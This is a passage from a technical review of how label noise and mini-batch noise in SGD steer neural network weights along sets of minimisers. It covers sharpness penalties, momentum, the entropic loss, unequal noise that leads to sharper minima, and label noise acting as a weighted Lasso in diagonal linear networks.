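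| Damian and colleagues | Near an approximate perfect fit | A fixed margin below the stability limit, with λ small | About 1/(ηλ^(1+δ)) steps, with δ at most ½ | At some step, the weights are close to a stationary point of L/λ + R |
| Li and colleagues | Anywhere from which gradient flow reaches the set | The limit as η goes to 0 | T/η² steps, for any fixed T | The weights follow a limiting equation along the set |

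The exponents in the first row fit the drift formula, since a drift of order η² per step over η^−1.6 steps covers a distance of order η^0.4. With η = 0.0001, and ignoring constants, the weights move 0.025 in 2.5 million steps. Blanc and colleagues also prove the converse, that where sharpness has zero slope along the set of minimisers, the weights stay within η^0.44 of where they began for the same period. Together, the two results identify which perfect fits training can stay near. But the distance goes to zero as η does, and Damian and colleagues point out that it must also be too small to change the predictions when the network has many weights.

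Damian and colleagues follow the weights further by chaining together many local analyses. In each one, they write the position of the weights around a reference point as the sum of three parts: the path of noiseless gradient descent on L + λR, a jitter that averages to zero, and a small error. They choose a new reference point further along before the error can grow. Each segment between reference points lowers L + λR by at least a fixed amount. Since L + λR cannot fall forever, the weights must come near a point where its gradient is almost zero.

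The conclusion concerns L/λ + R because, when λ is tiny, the gradient of L + λR is tiny at every minimiser, flat or not. Dividing by λ removes this problem. The word "close" is necessary because the jitter keeps the weights at a distance of order √λ from any fixed point. The number δ comes from an assumption that the gradient cannot be too small where the loss is still appreciable. For fixed σ and B, the guarantee needs between η^−2 and η^−2.5 steps.

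The guarantee holds for moderately large learning rates, provided that the batch is large enough to keep λ small. It does not ensure that training finds the flattest minimiser, because a stationary point can be a local minimum of the penalty with flatter solutions elsewhere, or even a saddle point. The theorem also does not guarantee that the weights stay at a stationary point after reaching it.

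### Tracking the end of the gradient flow

Li and colleagues describe the whole path by tracking Φ(θ), the point that gradient flow would reach if it started from weights θ near the set of minimisers and ran forever without noise. All points on one gradient-flow path have the same Φ, so in the limit of small steps, the fast return to the valley floor leaves Φ unchanged and only the noise changes it.

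In the two-weight network, gradient flow conserves the imbalance, so Φ(w₁, w₂) is the point on the same branch of the hyperbola with the same imbalance as (w₁, w₂). From (2, ½), one step with η = 0.01 and a residual of 1 moves the weights to (1.995, 0.480) and lowers their product to 0.958. Gradient flow from there returns to the hyperbola at about (1.99991, 0.50002) instead of (2, ½). A residual of −1 moves the weights the opposite way, but the return point is the same. In both cases, Φ changes by the average drift calculated earlier.

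For a general network, a kick δ changes Φ by

∂Φδ + ½∂²Φ(δ, δ),

up to smaller terms. At a minimiser, the first derivative ∂Φ keeps only the part of a kick that lies along the set of minimisers. Label noise has no such part, so the first term vanishes. The second term is of order η² and does not change sign when the kick does.

A theorem that Katzenberger proved in 1991 covers random processes that a very strong force holds near a surface. It gives their limiting motion in terms of the derivatives of Φ, but leaves those derivatives unspecified. Li and colleagues calculate them from the derivatives of the loss and adapt the theorem to SGD. If t is the number of steps multiplied by η², the limit for label noise is

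dθ/dt = −(σ²/4B) × (gradient of tr H along the set of minimisers).

This equation is deterministic because the fluctuations average out over 1/η² steps. Solving it for the two-weight network gives an imbalance that decays as e^(−σ²t), which matches the earlier table.

This is the strongest of the three descriptions because it specifies the path training takes as well as the kind of minimum it reaches. Li and colleagues used it to prove that label noise recovers sparse coefficients in a diagonal linear network. However, the theorem describes only the limit as η approaches zero and gives no error bound for a particular η. It also requires the minimisers to form a smooth surface on which the loss curves in a constant number of directions. All three theorems assume smooth outputs, so none of them strictly applies to ReLU networks.

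Their framework also covers other kinds of noise, but the result is rarely as simple. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* explains that SGD generally lowers a weighted sharpness. The weighting depends on the current jitter, and the drift does not account for how the jitter will change. With label noise, every curved direction is weighted equally, so SGD descends one fixed quantity. Damian and colleagues construct a case with ordinary mini-batch noise in which no such quantity exists and the network's parameters circle forever.

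### Flipped labels in classification

In classification, label noise means flipping labels at random. The flips also give the logistic loss a minimum, which it lacks on clean, separable data, because a very confident output incurs a large loss whenever the label is flipped. Damian and colleagues show that if each label is flipped with probability p, the expected logistic loss for two classes has its minimum at an output of log((1 − p)/p). For p = 0.2 this is 1.39, which corresponds to 80 per cent confidence in the true class. Networks that produce this output on every example form a set of minimisers along which the weights can drift.

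With label flips, the noise covariance is again proportional to the Hessian, so the same derivation applies with different constants. For the logistic loss, the penalty at small η is (η/4B) tr H for any flip probability p, but H depends on p because it equals p(1 − p) times the average of ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ. More frequent flips therefore strengthen the drift until p reaches ½, where the labels carry no information.

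With more than two classes, *Why (and When) does Local SGD Generalize Better than SGD?* (2023) uses label noise in which a flip chooses each wrong class with equal probability. The minimisers are then networks whose predicted probabilities match the distribution of the noisy labels. With ten classes and p = 0.2, this means 80 per cent for the true class and about 2.2 per cent for each of the others. At these minimisers, the covariance of the cross-entropy gradient equals the Hessian by a standard identity in statistics, which is the condition the drift argument needs.

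### Escaping from poor solutions on CIFAR-10

Damian and colleagues tested whether the drift occurs in a realistic network. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy loss, a batch size of 256 and labels flipped with probability 0.2. They started from two solutions that already classified the whole training set correctly but did worse than usual on new images.

The first solution came from running full-batch gradient descent with momentum for 2,000 epochs (passes through the data), and its test accuracy was 76 per cent. This stage used fixed, smoothed labels that matched the average of the later random flips, so switching to random flips added noise without changing the expected loss.

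For the second, they made ten copies of every image, blacked out a random 10 per cent of the pixels in each copy and gave the copies random labels. The network first memorised these 500,000 images and then learned the true labels with a learning rate of 0.01. It reached a test accuracy of only 48 per cent.

They ran SGD with label noise from each start for 1,000 epochs, or nearly 200,000 steps, and repeated every setting with three random seeds. The baseline was ordinary mini-batch SGD from random weights. With label noise, the network reached this baseline from the 76 per cent solution and came within one percentage point of it from the 48 per cent solution.

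Damian and colleagues found that, for both starting points, estimated sharpness fell as accuracy rose. They tried maximum learning rates from 0.02 to 5, and larger rates led to stronger flattening. Both results agree with the theory.

The experiment is good evidence that label noise can move a large network away from a bad perfect fit, but weaker evidence that the slow drift alone caused this. A minimiser with a curvature above 2/η is unstable at learning rate η even with clean labels, so instability may have pushed the weights out of the sharpest solutions at the higher rates. The learning rate also rose from zero over the first 300 epochs, which makes it hard to compare the speed of flattening with the predicted η². A run from the same starts, with the same schedule and fixed smoothed labels, would separate the effect of the random flips from that of the changing learning rate, which the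 baseline from random weights cannot do.

The sharpness curves are also indirect measurements. Damian and colleagues estimated the trace of the Hessian from the average squared size of the label noise in the gradient. In theory, the two quantities are proportional at a minimiser, but elsewhere the Hessian has a second part that this estimate misses. Because the weights jitter and the larger learning rates keep them further from a minimiser, the curves measure the sensitivity of the outputs more directly than they measure curvature.

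Damian and colleagues also made other choices that made the network easier to analyse but less typical. They used neither weight decay nor data augmentation, which means training on shifted or mirrored copies of the images. They replaced batch normalisation, which rescales each example using the rest of its batch, with group normalisation, which treats examples separately. This kept the noise from different examples independent, as the derivation assumes. Accuracy and sharpness both changed during training, so their strong correlation does not show that flatness improved accuracy.

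### What momentum adds

Most practical training uses *momentum*, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. A common value is β = 0.9. Damian and colleagues show that momentum changes the strength of the penalty to

λ = ησ²/(B(1 − β)),

so β = 0.9 makes λ ten times as large at the same η. The function R changes as well, to

R = −((1 + β)/(2η)) tr log(1 − (η/(2(1 + β)))H),

which still approaches ¼ tr H at small η. (The paper prints this formula without the first minus sign.) When Damian and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with β = 0.9, the results improved, and they attribute this to the larger λ.

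The tenfold figure can mislead, because momentum also makes each gradient count for more. A gradient contributes to the current step, then β times as much to the next, then β² times as much, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − β). Plain SGD with learning rate η/(1 − β) has the same λ and, at small learning rates, the same drift per step. When β = 0.9, adding momentum or raising the learning rate this way makes the drift a hundred times as fast, because drift speed is proportional to the square of the effective learning rate. Comparing runs with and without momentum at the same η therefore mostly compares two effective learning rates.

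*The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (Wang, Malladi and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion for SGD noise more broadly. Its theory indicates that SGD behaves similarly with and without momentum over short and long periods when the learning rate is small and gradient noise is the main source of instability. Momentum also brought limited benefits to optimisation and generalisation in experiments where the best learning rate was not very large, including training on the ImageNet photograph collection with small to medium batches and fine-tuning language models.

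Momentum has a clearer advantage near the stability limit. Along a direction of curvature h, descent with momentum is stable until ηh reaches 2(1 + β), while plain SGD with the equivalent learning rate η/(1 − β) is stable only until ηh reaches 2(1 − β). For β = 0.9 these limits are 3.8 and 0.2, so momentum allows an effective learning rate 19 times as large.

There is a limit to how far raising β can speed up the drift. Cowsik, Can and Glorioso (2022), in *Flatter, faster*, analysed label noise in the limit of weak noise. With momentum, the drift takes a number of steps proportional to (1 − β)²/η². But the memory of past steps lasts for about 1/(1 − β) steps, and the jitter cannot settle faster than that. As β approaches 1, the first time shrinks and the second grows. The fastest flattening occurs where they meet, at

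1 − β proportional to η^(2/3).

Both times are then of order η^(−2/3), whereas the drift takes time of order η^(−2) at fixed β. The effective learning rate η/(1 − β) is of order η^(1/3), far larger than η, so part of this speedup again comes from larger effective steps.

Cowsik and colleagues confirmed the exponent in small networks with linear, tanh and ReLU neurons. They then tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, starting from a full-batch solution with perfect training accuracy. After a fixed number of epochs with label noise, they returned the weights to the valley floor before measuring test accuracy. This removed the jitter, so the comparison depended only on how far and where the weights had moved along the valley. Across learning rates, the value of 1 − β that gave the highest test accuracy was proportional to η^0.66, almost exactly the predicted power of two thirds. Because they chose β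 by test accuracy, the match supports the predicted drift speed only if moving further along the valley also improves accuracy.

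## Does ordinary mini-batch noise have the same effect?

Like label noise, mini-batch noise can move the weights along the set of minimisers, but it fades as the network fits its data. If the network can fit every example exactly, the noise falls to zero and the weights stop moving. If some error remains, the noise persists, but it can lead to sharper rather than flatter minima.

### Noise that fades as the fit improves

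In the two-weight network, mini-batch noise has little effect when an exact fit exists. *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations* (Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the network's rule for the imbalance D holds for any loss that depends on the weights only through the product w₁w₂, if the residual is replaced by g, the derivative of the mini-batch loss with respect to that product.

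Suppose the inputs follow a standard normal distribution and each label equals its input, so that w₁w₂ = 1 fits every example. Then g = x²(w₁w₂ − 1) for a batch of one example x, and g = w₁w₂ − 1 for the full data set, because x² averages 1. Since x⁴ averages 3, g² is on average three times as large for the single-example batches. Starting from (2, 1) with η = 0.01, full-batch descent removes about 0.1 per cent of the imbalance and mini-batch SGD removes a little under 0.4 per cent. Both stop reducing it once they fit the data. Fresh label noise with σ = 1 removes about 0.4 per cent every 40 steps or so, for as long as training runs.

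For larger networks, Damian and colleagues split each update into a full-batch step, mini-batch noise and label noise. Near a perfect fit, the mini-batch noise is proportional to the small remaining errors, while the label noise is proportional to σ. They prove that the label noise dominates, so mini-batch noise contributes nothing to the penalty they derive.

However, many networks never fit their data exactly. The data may contain contradictory labels, or the input may not determine the answer, as when a model predicts the next word of a text. Sampling then produces lasting noise even if nobody alters the labels. Classification with cross-entropy loss is an intermediate case. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, point out that with fixed labels, every example's gradient reaches zero only in the limit of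 infinite weights. The noise therefore fades but never fully disappears.

### The entropic loss

To find out where lasting mini-batch noise leads, theorists extend the finite-step correction of full-batch descent. That correction replaces the loss L with L + (η/4)‖∇L‖². The same calculation applies to the loss ℓ_b of a single mini-batch b and gives ℓ_b + (η/4)‖∇ℓ_b‖². Averaging over all mini-batches produces the *entropic loss*,

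F = L + (η/4) × average of ‖∇ℓ_b‖².

Arditi and colleagues trace this idea to two earlier works. Smith and colleagues derived a related correction in 2021 for SGD that reshuffles a finite data set, and Ziyin, Xu and Chuang introduced the averaged form under its current name in 2025.

A mini-batch gradient is the full gradient plus a sampling error that averages to zero. The average of its squared length is therefore the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance of the error. If a batch contains B independently drawn examples, and ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, this gives

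F = L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4B) × average of ‖∇ℓᵢ − ∇L‖².

The middle term is the full-batch correction, which is zero at every minimiser. The last term comes from sampling, and the average in it is the *gradient fluctuation*. At a minimiser, where ∇L = 0, the gradient fluctuation is the average of ‖∇ℓᵢ‖², so it is zero only if every example's gradient is zero.

We can check this on the two-weight network with label noise. On the hyperbola, ‖∇ℓᵢ‖² averages σ²(w₁² + w₂²), which is σ² times the sharpness. The last term is then (ησ²/4B) tr H, the same penalty we derived earlier from the jitter across the valley.

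The averaging step does not prove that SGD follows F. If SGD reshuffles the data and uses each example once per epoch, the average position of the weights after an epoch includes the averaged penalty, to order η². If SGD draws each batch independently, the average position after several steps includes only the full-batch correction to this order, and sampling acts indirectly, through the jitter. The entropic loss still gives the right average change in any quantity that gradient flow would conserve on each batch separately, such as the imbalance D, but this is not guaranteed for other movements along the set of minimisers.

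### Why fluctuation differs from sharpness

Take a network with several outputs f₁, f₂, … and squared-error loss. Suppose training has reached a minimiser where the only remaining errors are random, with mean zero and variance σⱼ² on output j, independent of the input and of one another. Then

sharpness = sum over outputs of the average of ‖∇fⱼ‖²,

gradient fluctuation = sum over outputs of σⱼ² × the average of ‖∇fⱼ‖².

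The sums for the sharpness and the fluctuation contain the same sensitivities of the outputs to the weights, but the fluctuation multiplies each sensitivity by the variance of the noise on that output. If the variances are equal, the fluctuation is a fixed multiple of the sharpness, so lowering one lowers the other. If they are unequal, training can reduce the fluctuation by making the noisier outputs less sensitive, even if the less noisy outputs become much more sensitive.

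Xu and colleagues, in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, show that the fluctuation lies between the sharpness times the smallest noise variance and the sharpness times the largest. (The paper prints this inequality with the two quantities swapped.) With one output, the bounds are equal. They note that earlier theories of label noise considered only one output, so those theories could not have revealed the difference between fluctuation and sharpness.

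### Unequal noise selects sharper minima

Xu and colleagues solved the problem exactly for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in turn. The smallest case that shows the effect has two layers, two inputs and two outputs. The inputs are independent with variance 1. Each label is the corresponding input plus noise, and the noise has variance 1 on the first output and s² on the second. The best function is therefore the identity, so the second layer has to undo whatever the first does.

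It is enough to consider layers that stretch each coordinate separately, by a₁ and a₂ in the first layer and by 1/a₁ and 1/a₂ in the second. With the loss defined as half the squared error,

sharpness = 2(a₁² + a₂² + 1/a₁² + 1/a₂²),

fluctuation = (1 + s²)(a₁² + a₂²) + 2(1/a₁² + s²/a₂²).

The sharpness does not depend on s. Its minimum is 8, at a₁ = a₂ = 1. Setting the derivatives of the fluctuation to zero gives a different point,

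a₁⁴ = 2/(1 + s²) and a₂⁴ = 2s²/(1 + s²).

The table compares the flattest minimiser with the one where the fluctuation is lowest.

| s | a₁ | a₂ | Fluctuation at the flattest point | Lowest fluctuation | Sharpness at lowest fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.16 | 40 | 35.8 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 1.19 | 404 | 313 | 18.7 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 1.19 | 40,004 | 28,600 | 146 |

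The second layer causes the extra sharpness. An output's error passes back through the second layer into the first layer's gradient, so a small second-layer weight on the noisy output reduces the noise in that gradient. The quiet output barely contributes to the fluctuation, so its second-layer weight can grow, to 1.5 at s = 3 and 2.7 at s = 10, which lets its first-layer weight shrink. The sharpness counts both outputs equally, so it rises with that large weight. It grows roughly in proportion to s, without limit. Multiplying all the noise by the same factor changes how fast the weights drift but not where they end up.

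Xu and colleagues prove that, for any depth and any linear target, all minimisers of the entropic loss have the same Hessian eigenvalues in the limit of small η. These minimisers are the flattest possible if the noise is equal in all output directions and, when the target uses every output, only if it is. (The paper omits the condition on the target, but when the target is zero on some outputs, some kinds of uneven noise on those outputs still give the flattest possible solution.) If κ is the largest noise variance divided by the smallest and L is the number of layers, the sharpness lies between a constant times L√κ and a constant times Lκ.

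This theorem describes the minimisers of the entropic loss. It does not prove that SGD converges to them, so the evidence for that convergence is experimental.

In a three-layer linear network, SGD reached the lowest possible sharpness when the noise on the two outputs was equal, but sharpness rose during training when the noise had standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. Runs that started from weights of different sizes converged to the same sharpness, which suggests that the noise, rather than the starting point, determined the solution. When Xu and colleagues switched one of the linear runs from SGD to gradient descent on a single large batch, the sharpness stopped rising. This is good evidence that sampling noise caused the sharpening. It also distinguishes the effect from *progressive sharpening* in full-batch training, where the shape of the loss itself moves the weights into sharper regions.

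The non-linear tests used small ReLU networks, a recurrent network (RNN), which processes its inputs in sequence, and a small transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Most of them learned to imitate a larger random network from noisy labels. In one classification test, a ReLU network learned handwritten digits with random label errors that were ten times as strong for five of the digits as for the other five. Sharpness rose as the noise became more uneven, but levelled off once the noise was very uneven. Xu and colleagues attribute the plateau to training time, because networks take very long to reach the sharpest solutions when the noise is very uneven.

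These tests support the direction of the effect more than its exact size. The imitating networks had only 4 hidden units, while the networks they imitated had 100, so part of the remaining error came from their small size, not the labels. The uneven runs also had less total noise, because the researchers lowered the noise on some outputs and left the rest unchanged. In theory the total noise affects only speed, but speed matters in a run of limited length.

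Xu and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism might operate in language models, because common function words such as "the" are easy to predict while nouns and verbs are not. The noise would then differ greatly between outputs, which could sharpen the solution. They did not test this on a language model.

### Learning the identity in higher dimensions

Arditi and colleagues tested the predicted weights in more detail. The larger versions of their identity experiment mostly had 16 inputs and outputs. Each layer's effective weight matrix again includes the shortcut that adds the layer's input to its output.

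With equal noise on all outputs, the entropic loss is lowest when the first effective layer is an *orthogonal matrix*, which rotates or reflects its input without stretching it, and the second layer undoes that transformation. Setting every trained weight to zero is one such solution, because the shortcuts then make each effective layer the identity, which passes its input through unchanged, but the other solutions have the same entropic loss. In 16 runs, SGD ended close to orthogonal matrices that were not the identity. Adding weight decay, which penalises large trained weights, moved the solutions close to the identity.

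With unequal noise, the first layer's singular values should equal the fourth roots of the noise variances, once these are rescaled to average 1. The stretches a₁ and a₂ in the table above follow the same law. Arditi and colleagues varied the noise variance by a factor of 100 between outputs and tried nine combinations of learning rate and batch size. They averaged the first layer's W₁ᵀW₁ matrix over the last quarter of training. The result differed from the prediction by 0.5 to 4.8 per cent, whereas the identity matrix would have differed by 58.5 per cent. Weight decay pulled the singular values towards 1, but in theory no finite amount of it removes the noise's effect entirely.

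In deeper chains, only the first and last layers reflect the unequal noise. Every layer between them becomes an orthogonal matrix times a constant, as experiments with three, four and five layers confirmed. If one output has no noise, the entropic loss has no minimum on the set of minimisers, so the first layer keeps shrinking in that direction and the last layer keeps growing.

The result is very different if each trained matrix W is itself a product AB of two trained matrices. The network can represent the same functions, but the gradient for A now contains B as a factor, and the gradient for B contains A. When both are zero, every example's gradient is zero, however noisy its label. This is the only minimiser where the gradient does not fluctuate. Arditi and colleagues started both versions from the same non-zero functions and trained them for 800,000 steps with equal noise. They then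 measured how much the trained parts added to the signal, as a fraction of the input's size, and summed this over the two layers. The total was 0.91 for the single matrices and 0.0016 for the products. In networks with ReLU neurons, the totals were 0.87 and 0.0028.

### When no fixed penalty describes the drift

The entropic loss predicts SGD's solution less accurately when the inputs vary most along one set of axes and the label noise along another. Arditi and colleagues tested this in two dimensions by rotating the axes of the input distribution relative to those of the noise. When the axes lined up, SGD came close to the predicted solution. At 45 degrees the discrepancy was larger, and it did not disappear at smaller learning rates. It also grew as the distributions became more elongated. They did not identify the cause.

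A more basic objection is that some mini-batch noise cannot correspond to any fixed penalty. Damian and colleagues give an example in which the parameters circle forever, which would be impossible if they kept moving downhill on a fixed function.

A simple construction shows how such circling can arise. Let the minimisers form a circle with position φ, and let the loss curve upwards in four directions away from it, with these curvatures and jitter variances:

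| Direction | Curvature | Jitter variance, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + cos φ | 1 + sin φ |
| 2 | 2 − cos φ | 1 − sin φ |
| 3 | 2 + sin φ | 1 − cos φ |
| 4 | 2 − sin φ | 1 + cos φ |

The sharpness is 8 everywhere on the circle, so the usual label noise would cause no drift. Here, the jitter in each direction pushes φ by −½ times its variance times the slope of that direction's curvature with respect to φ. The four pushes add up to sin²φ + cos²φ = 1, so the weights move around the circle at constant speed. At every point, the jitter is stronger in the directions whose curvature falls as φ increases. The weights move toward lower curvature in those directions, but the noise shifts to other directions as they move, so they keep going.

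### How the noise scales with curvature

The strength of the noise in each direction determines which measure of curvature the drift lowers. Suppose the kicks in a direction with curvature h have variance η²ch^γ, where c and γ are constants. A small-step calculation like the one for label noise gives a jitter variance of ηch^(γ−1)/2. The average slope along the valley is then (ηc/4)h^(γ−1) times the slope of h, which for γ above zero is the slope of (ηc/(4γ))h^γ.

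| Noise | γ | What the drift lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Gaussian noise on every weight | 0 | Sum of the logarithms of the curvatures |
| Fresh label noise with one output | 1 | Sum of the curvatures |
| Noise that grows faster than curvature | 1.4 | Sum of the curvatures to the power 1.4 |

Equal Gaussian noise does slightly bias the weights toward flat places. The entropic loss does not capture this bias because such noise has the same average size everywhere. But the noise also makes the weights move randomly along the valley, as in the experiment by Ziyin, Li and Ueda. In the two-weight network, independent random changes of variance τ² to each weight add the same amount to the average of w₁² and of w₂², so they leave D unchanged on average. They also change D randomly, with a variance of about 4τ²(w₁² + w₂²), so the imbalance spreads out. This variance is largest at the sharpest points.

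Many theories assume that mini-batch noise, like label noise, has a covariance proportional to the Hessian. For cross-entropy loss, the usual argument requires the network's predicted probabilities to match the true distribution of the labels. Zhang and colleagues object that a network with finite weights cannot match fixed labels exactly, so they measured how the noise covariance relates to the Hessian in trained networks.

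They first tested whether the noise and the curvature have the same principal directions. In a convolutional image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, they measured the noise along the 100 sharpest directions of the loss. The average correlation between the noise in two different directions was 0.066, compared with about 0.2 after they rotated the noise at random. The two sets of directions therefore match approximately but not exactly.

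Within single fully connected layers, the noise variance closely followed a power of the curvature over the 1,000 sharpest directions. The exponent was close to 1 for squared error and above 1 for cross-entropy, reaching about 1.4. Zhang and colleagues explain this by approximating the noise covariance as the average squared curvature across examples, whereas the Hessian is the average curvature. If no example has negative curvature, this approximation implies an exponent between 1 and 2. In the cross-entropy networks, the examples with the greatest curvature also lined up best with the sharpest directions of the overall loss. When the researchers replaced each example's largest curvature with the average value, the exponent fell towards 1.

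An exponent of 1.4 would make the drift favour reducing the largest curvatures. If one direction had 100 times the curvature of another, the push on it would be about six times as strong for the same change in h, whereas label noise would push equally on both. This extrapolation assumes that c stays constant as the weights move. Zhang and colleagues compared directions within one trained network, but the drift also depends on how the noise changes from one minimiser to the next. Their exponents also varied between layers, falling towards the output in a network with several hidden layers, so a single power law may not describe a whole network.

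## When does label noise make weights sparse?

A flat solution is not always sparse, as the two-weight network showed. In diagonal linear networks, however, sharpness acts as a penalty on the size of each coefficient that favours coefficients of exactly zero.

### From curvature to a weighted L1 norm

Suppose each coefficient of a linear model is a difference of squares, wⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ², where u and v are the trained weights. The sharpness at a perfect fit is the average squared sensitivity of the outputs to these weights. On example i, the output has slope 2xᵢⱼuⱼ with respect to uⱼ and −2xᵢⱼvⱼ with respect to vⱼ. Squaring the slopes and averaging over the n examples gives the formula that Li and colleagues use,

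sharpness = (4/n) × sum over j of hⱼ(uⱼ² + vⱼ²),

where hⱼ is the sum of the squared values of input j over the training set.

Many pairs of weights give the same coefficient. For example, (1, 0) and (√2, 1) both give wⱼ = 1, but uⱼ² + vⱼ² is 1 at (1, 0) and 3 at (√2, 1). The smallest possible value is |wⱼ|, which requires one of the two weights to be zero. The lowest sharpness that a set of coefficients allows is therefore

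(4/n) × sum over j of hⱼ|wⱼ|.

This is a weighted L1 norm. With n examples, at least one of the exact fits that minimise it has at most n non-zero coefficients. With 40 examples and 100 coefficients, that fit has at least 60 zeros.

The update rule shows how label noise reaches such a point. A step on one example with residual r multiplies uⱼ by 1 − 2ηrxⱼ and vⱼ by 1 + 2ηrxⱼ, so

uⱼvⱼ → uⱼvⱼ(1 − 4η²r²xⱼ²).

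This is the imbalance rule of the two-weight network in rotated coordinates, so fresh label noise shrinks each product until one weight in the pair is negligible. The products shrink faster for larger inputs, and this difference in speed also changes the coefficients.

### Two sparse solutions to one problem

For a single example with inputs (1, 2) and target 2, every exact fit satisfies w₁ + 2w₂ = 2. The label-noise penalty is proportional to |w₁| + 4|w₂|. Among the exact fits, this sum is smallest at (2, 0), which uses only the first input. The sum is 2 there, compared with 4 at (0, 1). Gradient flow from tiny equal weights instead approaches the fit with the smallest L1 norm, (0, 1), which uses only the second input. Its L1 norm is 1, compared with 2 at (2, 0).

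We can follow label noise from one solution to the other. Here v is negligible, and gradient flow conserves u₂/u₁², because u₂ changes at twice the relative rate of u₁. A finite step multiplies this ratio by

1 − (2ηr/(1 − 2ηr))²,

which lowers it whether r is positive or negative. With η = 0.01 and σ = 1, the quantity w₂/w₁² falls by a factor of e about every 1,250 steps. The table starts where gradient flow ends if all weights begin at 0.01, and then adds label noise. It uses the leading-order rule.

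| Steps with label noise | w₁ | w₂ | Plain L1 norm | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 16.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 15.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 14.1 |
| 15,000 | 1.66 | 0.17 | 1.83 | 9.4 |
| 20,000 | 1.99 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 8.0 |

The plain L1 norm doubles while the sharpness halves. Around the middle of the run, neither coefficient is close to zero, so stopping there leaves the weights less sparse than they were before the noise began. Smaller initial weights also delay the switch, and starting at 0.0001 instead of 0.01 roughly doubles the time it takes.

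The two procedures give different results because input scale affects them in opposite ways. To contribute an amount c to the output through an input of size x, the model needs a coefficient of c/x. This adds c/x to the plain L1 norm but cx to the weighted one, so gradient flow from tiny weights is biased toward large inputs and label noise toward small ones. Changing an input's unit from metres to centimetres could therefore change which inputs the model uses. If every input has the same sum of squares hⱼ, the two norms are proportional.

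### Recovering a sparse target from a large start

Random data with inputs of equal variance come close to that case, and most of the recovery theorems assume such data. *Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) studied the version with wⱼ = vⱼ², which allows only non-negative coefficients. There, r of the d true coefficients equal 1 and the rest are zero. The inputs are Gaussian, and all weights start at the same value τ, which may be large.

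A random walk illustrates the effect of the noise. Each step multiplies a weight by 1 + η or 1 − η with equal probability, so the average stays the same but the typical value shrinks toward zero. With η = 0.5, one step up and one step down multiply the weight by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. After 50 of each, a weight that started at 1 is below one millionth, and only rare, enormous values keep the average at 1. Label noise has this effect in a diagonal network because the random change to each weight is proportional to the weight itself.

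HaoChen and colleagues proved that about r² examples are enough for training with label noise to recover the target, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their procedure uses three successively lower learning rates. At the highest rate, the noise affects the weights more than the data does and shrinks every weight below 1/d. At the middle rate, the weights that the target needs grow back while the others keep shrinking. The lowest rate then brings the needed weights as close to the target as desired.

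The theorem requires very strong noise, with a standard deviation of at least about τ²d². With 100 coefficients and starting weights of 1, the minimum is around 10,000, while the true labels are only of size √r. The proof therefore covers noise that erases the initial weights, not the slow drift at small learning rates.

Adding equal Gaussian noise to every weight does not make them sparse. HaoChen and colleagues proved that if all true coefficients are zero and there are at most a third as many examples as coefficients, training with such noise has no stationary distribution at any noise strength. The zero solution is the flattest, but the other exact fits take up so much volume that the weights drift away from zero among them. In a simulation with 100 coefficients, label noise and mini-batch noise both gave better solutions than the best-tuned Gaussian noise.

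A similar contrast appeared in VGG19, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100 photographs. Adding label noise to large-batch training reduced the error by around 15 per cent and matched small-batch training, while Gaussian noise reduced it by around 2 per cent. This is evidence that the form of the noise matters in a real network, but the comparison measured only classification error, not sparsity.

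### How many examples recovery takes

Li and colleagues extended the recovery result to small learning rates by applying their limiting equation to the model with both u and v. For a target with k non-zero coefficients and inputs that are Gaussian or ±1, they proved that training with label noise recovers the target from on the order of k ln d examples. This works from almost any initial weights with a small enough constant learning rate.

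The proof goes further than the general theorems on label noise, which guarantee at best convergence to a stationary point of the sharpness. In this model, the stationary points all lie where some weights are zero, at the edge of the region the limiting equation covers. Li and colleagues showed that the drift can settle only at the global minimum, which is the sparse target.

In the lazy regime, gradient descent needs on the order of d examples, where d is the number of coefficients. With n Gaussian examples, its expected error on new data is provably at least 1 − n/d times the error from always predicting zero. For 100 examples and 1,000 coefficients, that is 90 per cent of the error from always predicting zero, because the lazy solution lies in the span of the training inputs, and 100 random directions capture on average only a tenth of the target's squared length.

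Training with label noise needs about k ln d examples, while gradient flow from large initial weights needs about d. Gradient flow from small initial weights also needs only about k ln d, as does the *Lasso*, a standard regression method that adds an L1 penalty to the squared error. Label noise removes the need for small initial weights, but it requires a number of steps proportional to 1/η².

### Label noise as a Lasso

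The resemblance to the Lasso is more than an analogy. Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion (2022), in *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation*, analysed a continuous-time model of label noise with wⱼ = uⱼ². Random kicks proportional to a weight lower its average logarithm by half their variance. This gives log wⱼ a steady downward push proportional to hⱼ, exactly as an L1 penalty would in this model. With λ = ησ²/B and the loss defined as half the average squared error, the noise acts as if training minimised

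loss + λ × sum over j of (hⱼ/n)|wⱼ|.

For given coefficients, the added term equals the smallest possible value of (λ/4) tr H, so it matches the penalty from the general drift argument. As λ shrinks to zero, the solution approaches the exact fit with the smallest weighted L1 norm. In the two-input example, the Lasso solution is (2 − λ, 0), which is (1.99, 0) for the values in the table.

The equivalence requires three conditions on the data. First, an exact fit with non-negative coefficients must exist. Second, no input may be zero on every example. Third, there must be exactly one set of inputs S that can fit the data and also satisfies a condition on every input k outside S. When input k is approximated as closely as possible by a combination of the inputs in S, hₖ must exceed the same combination of their h values.

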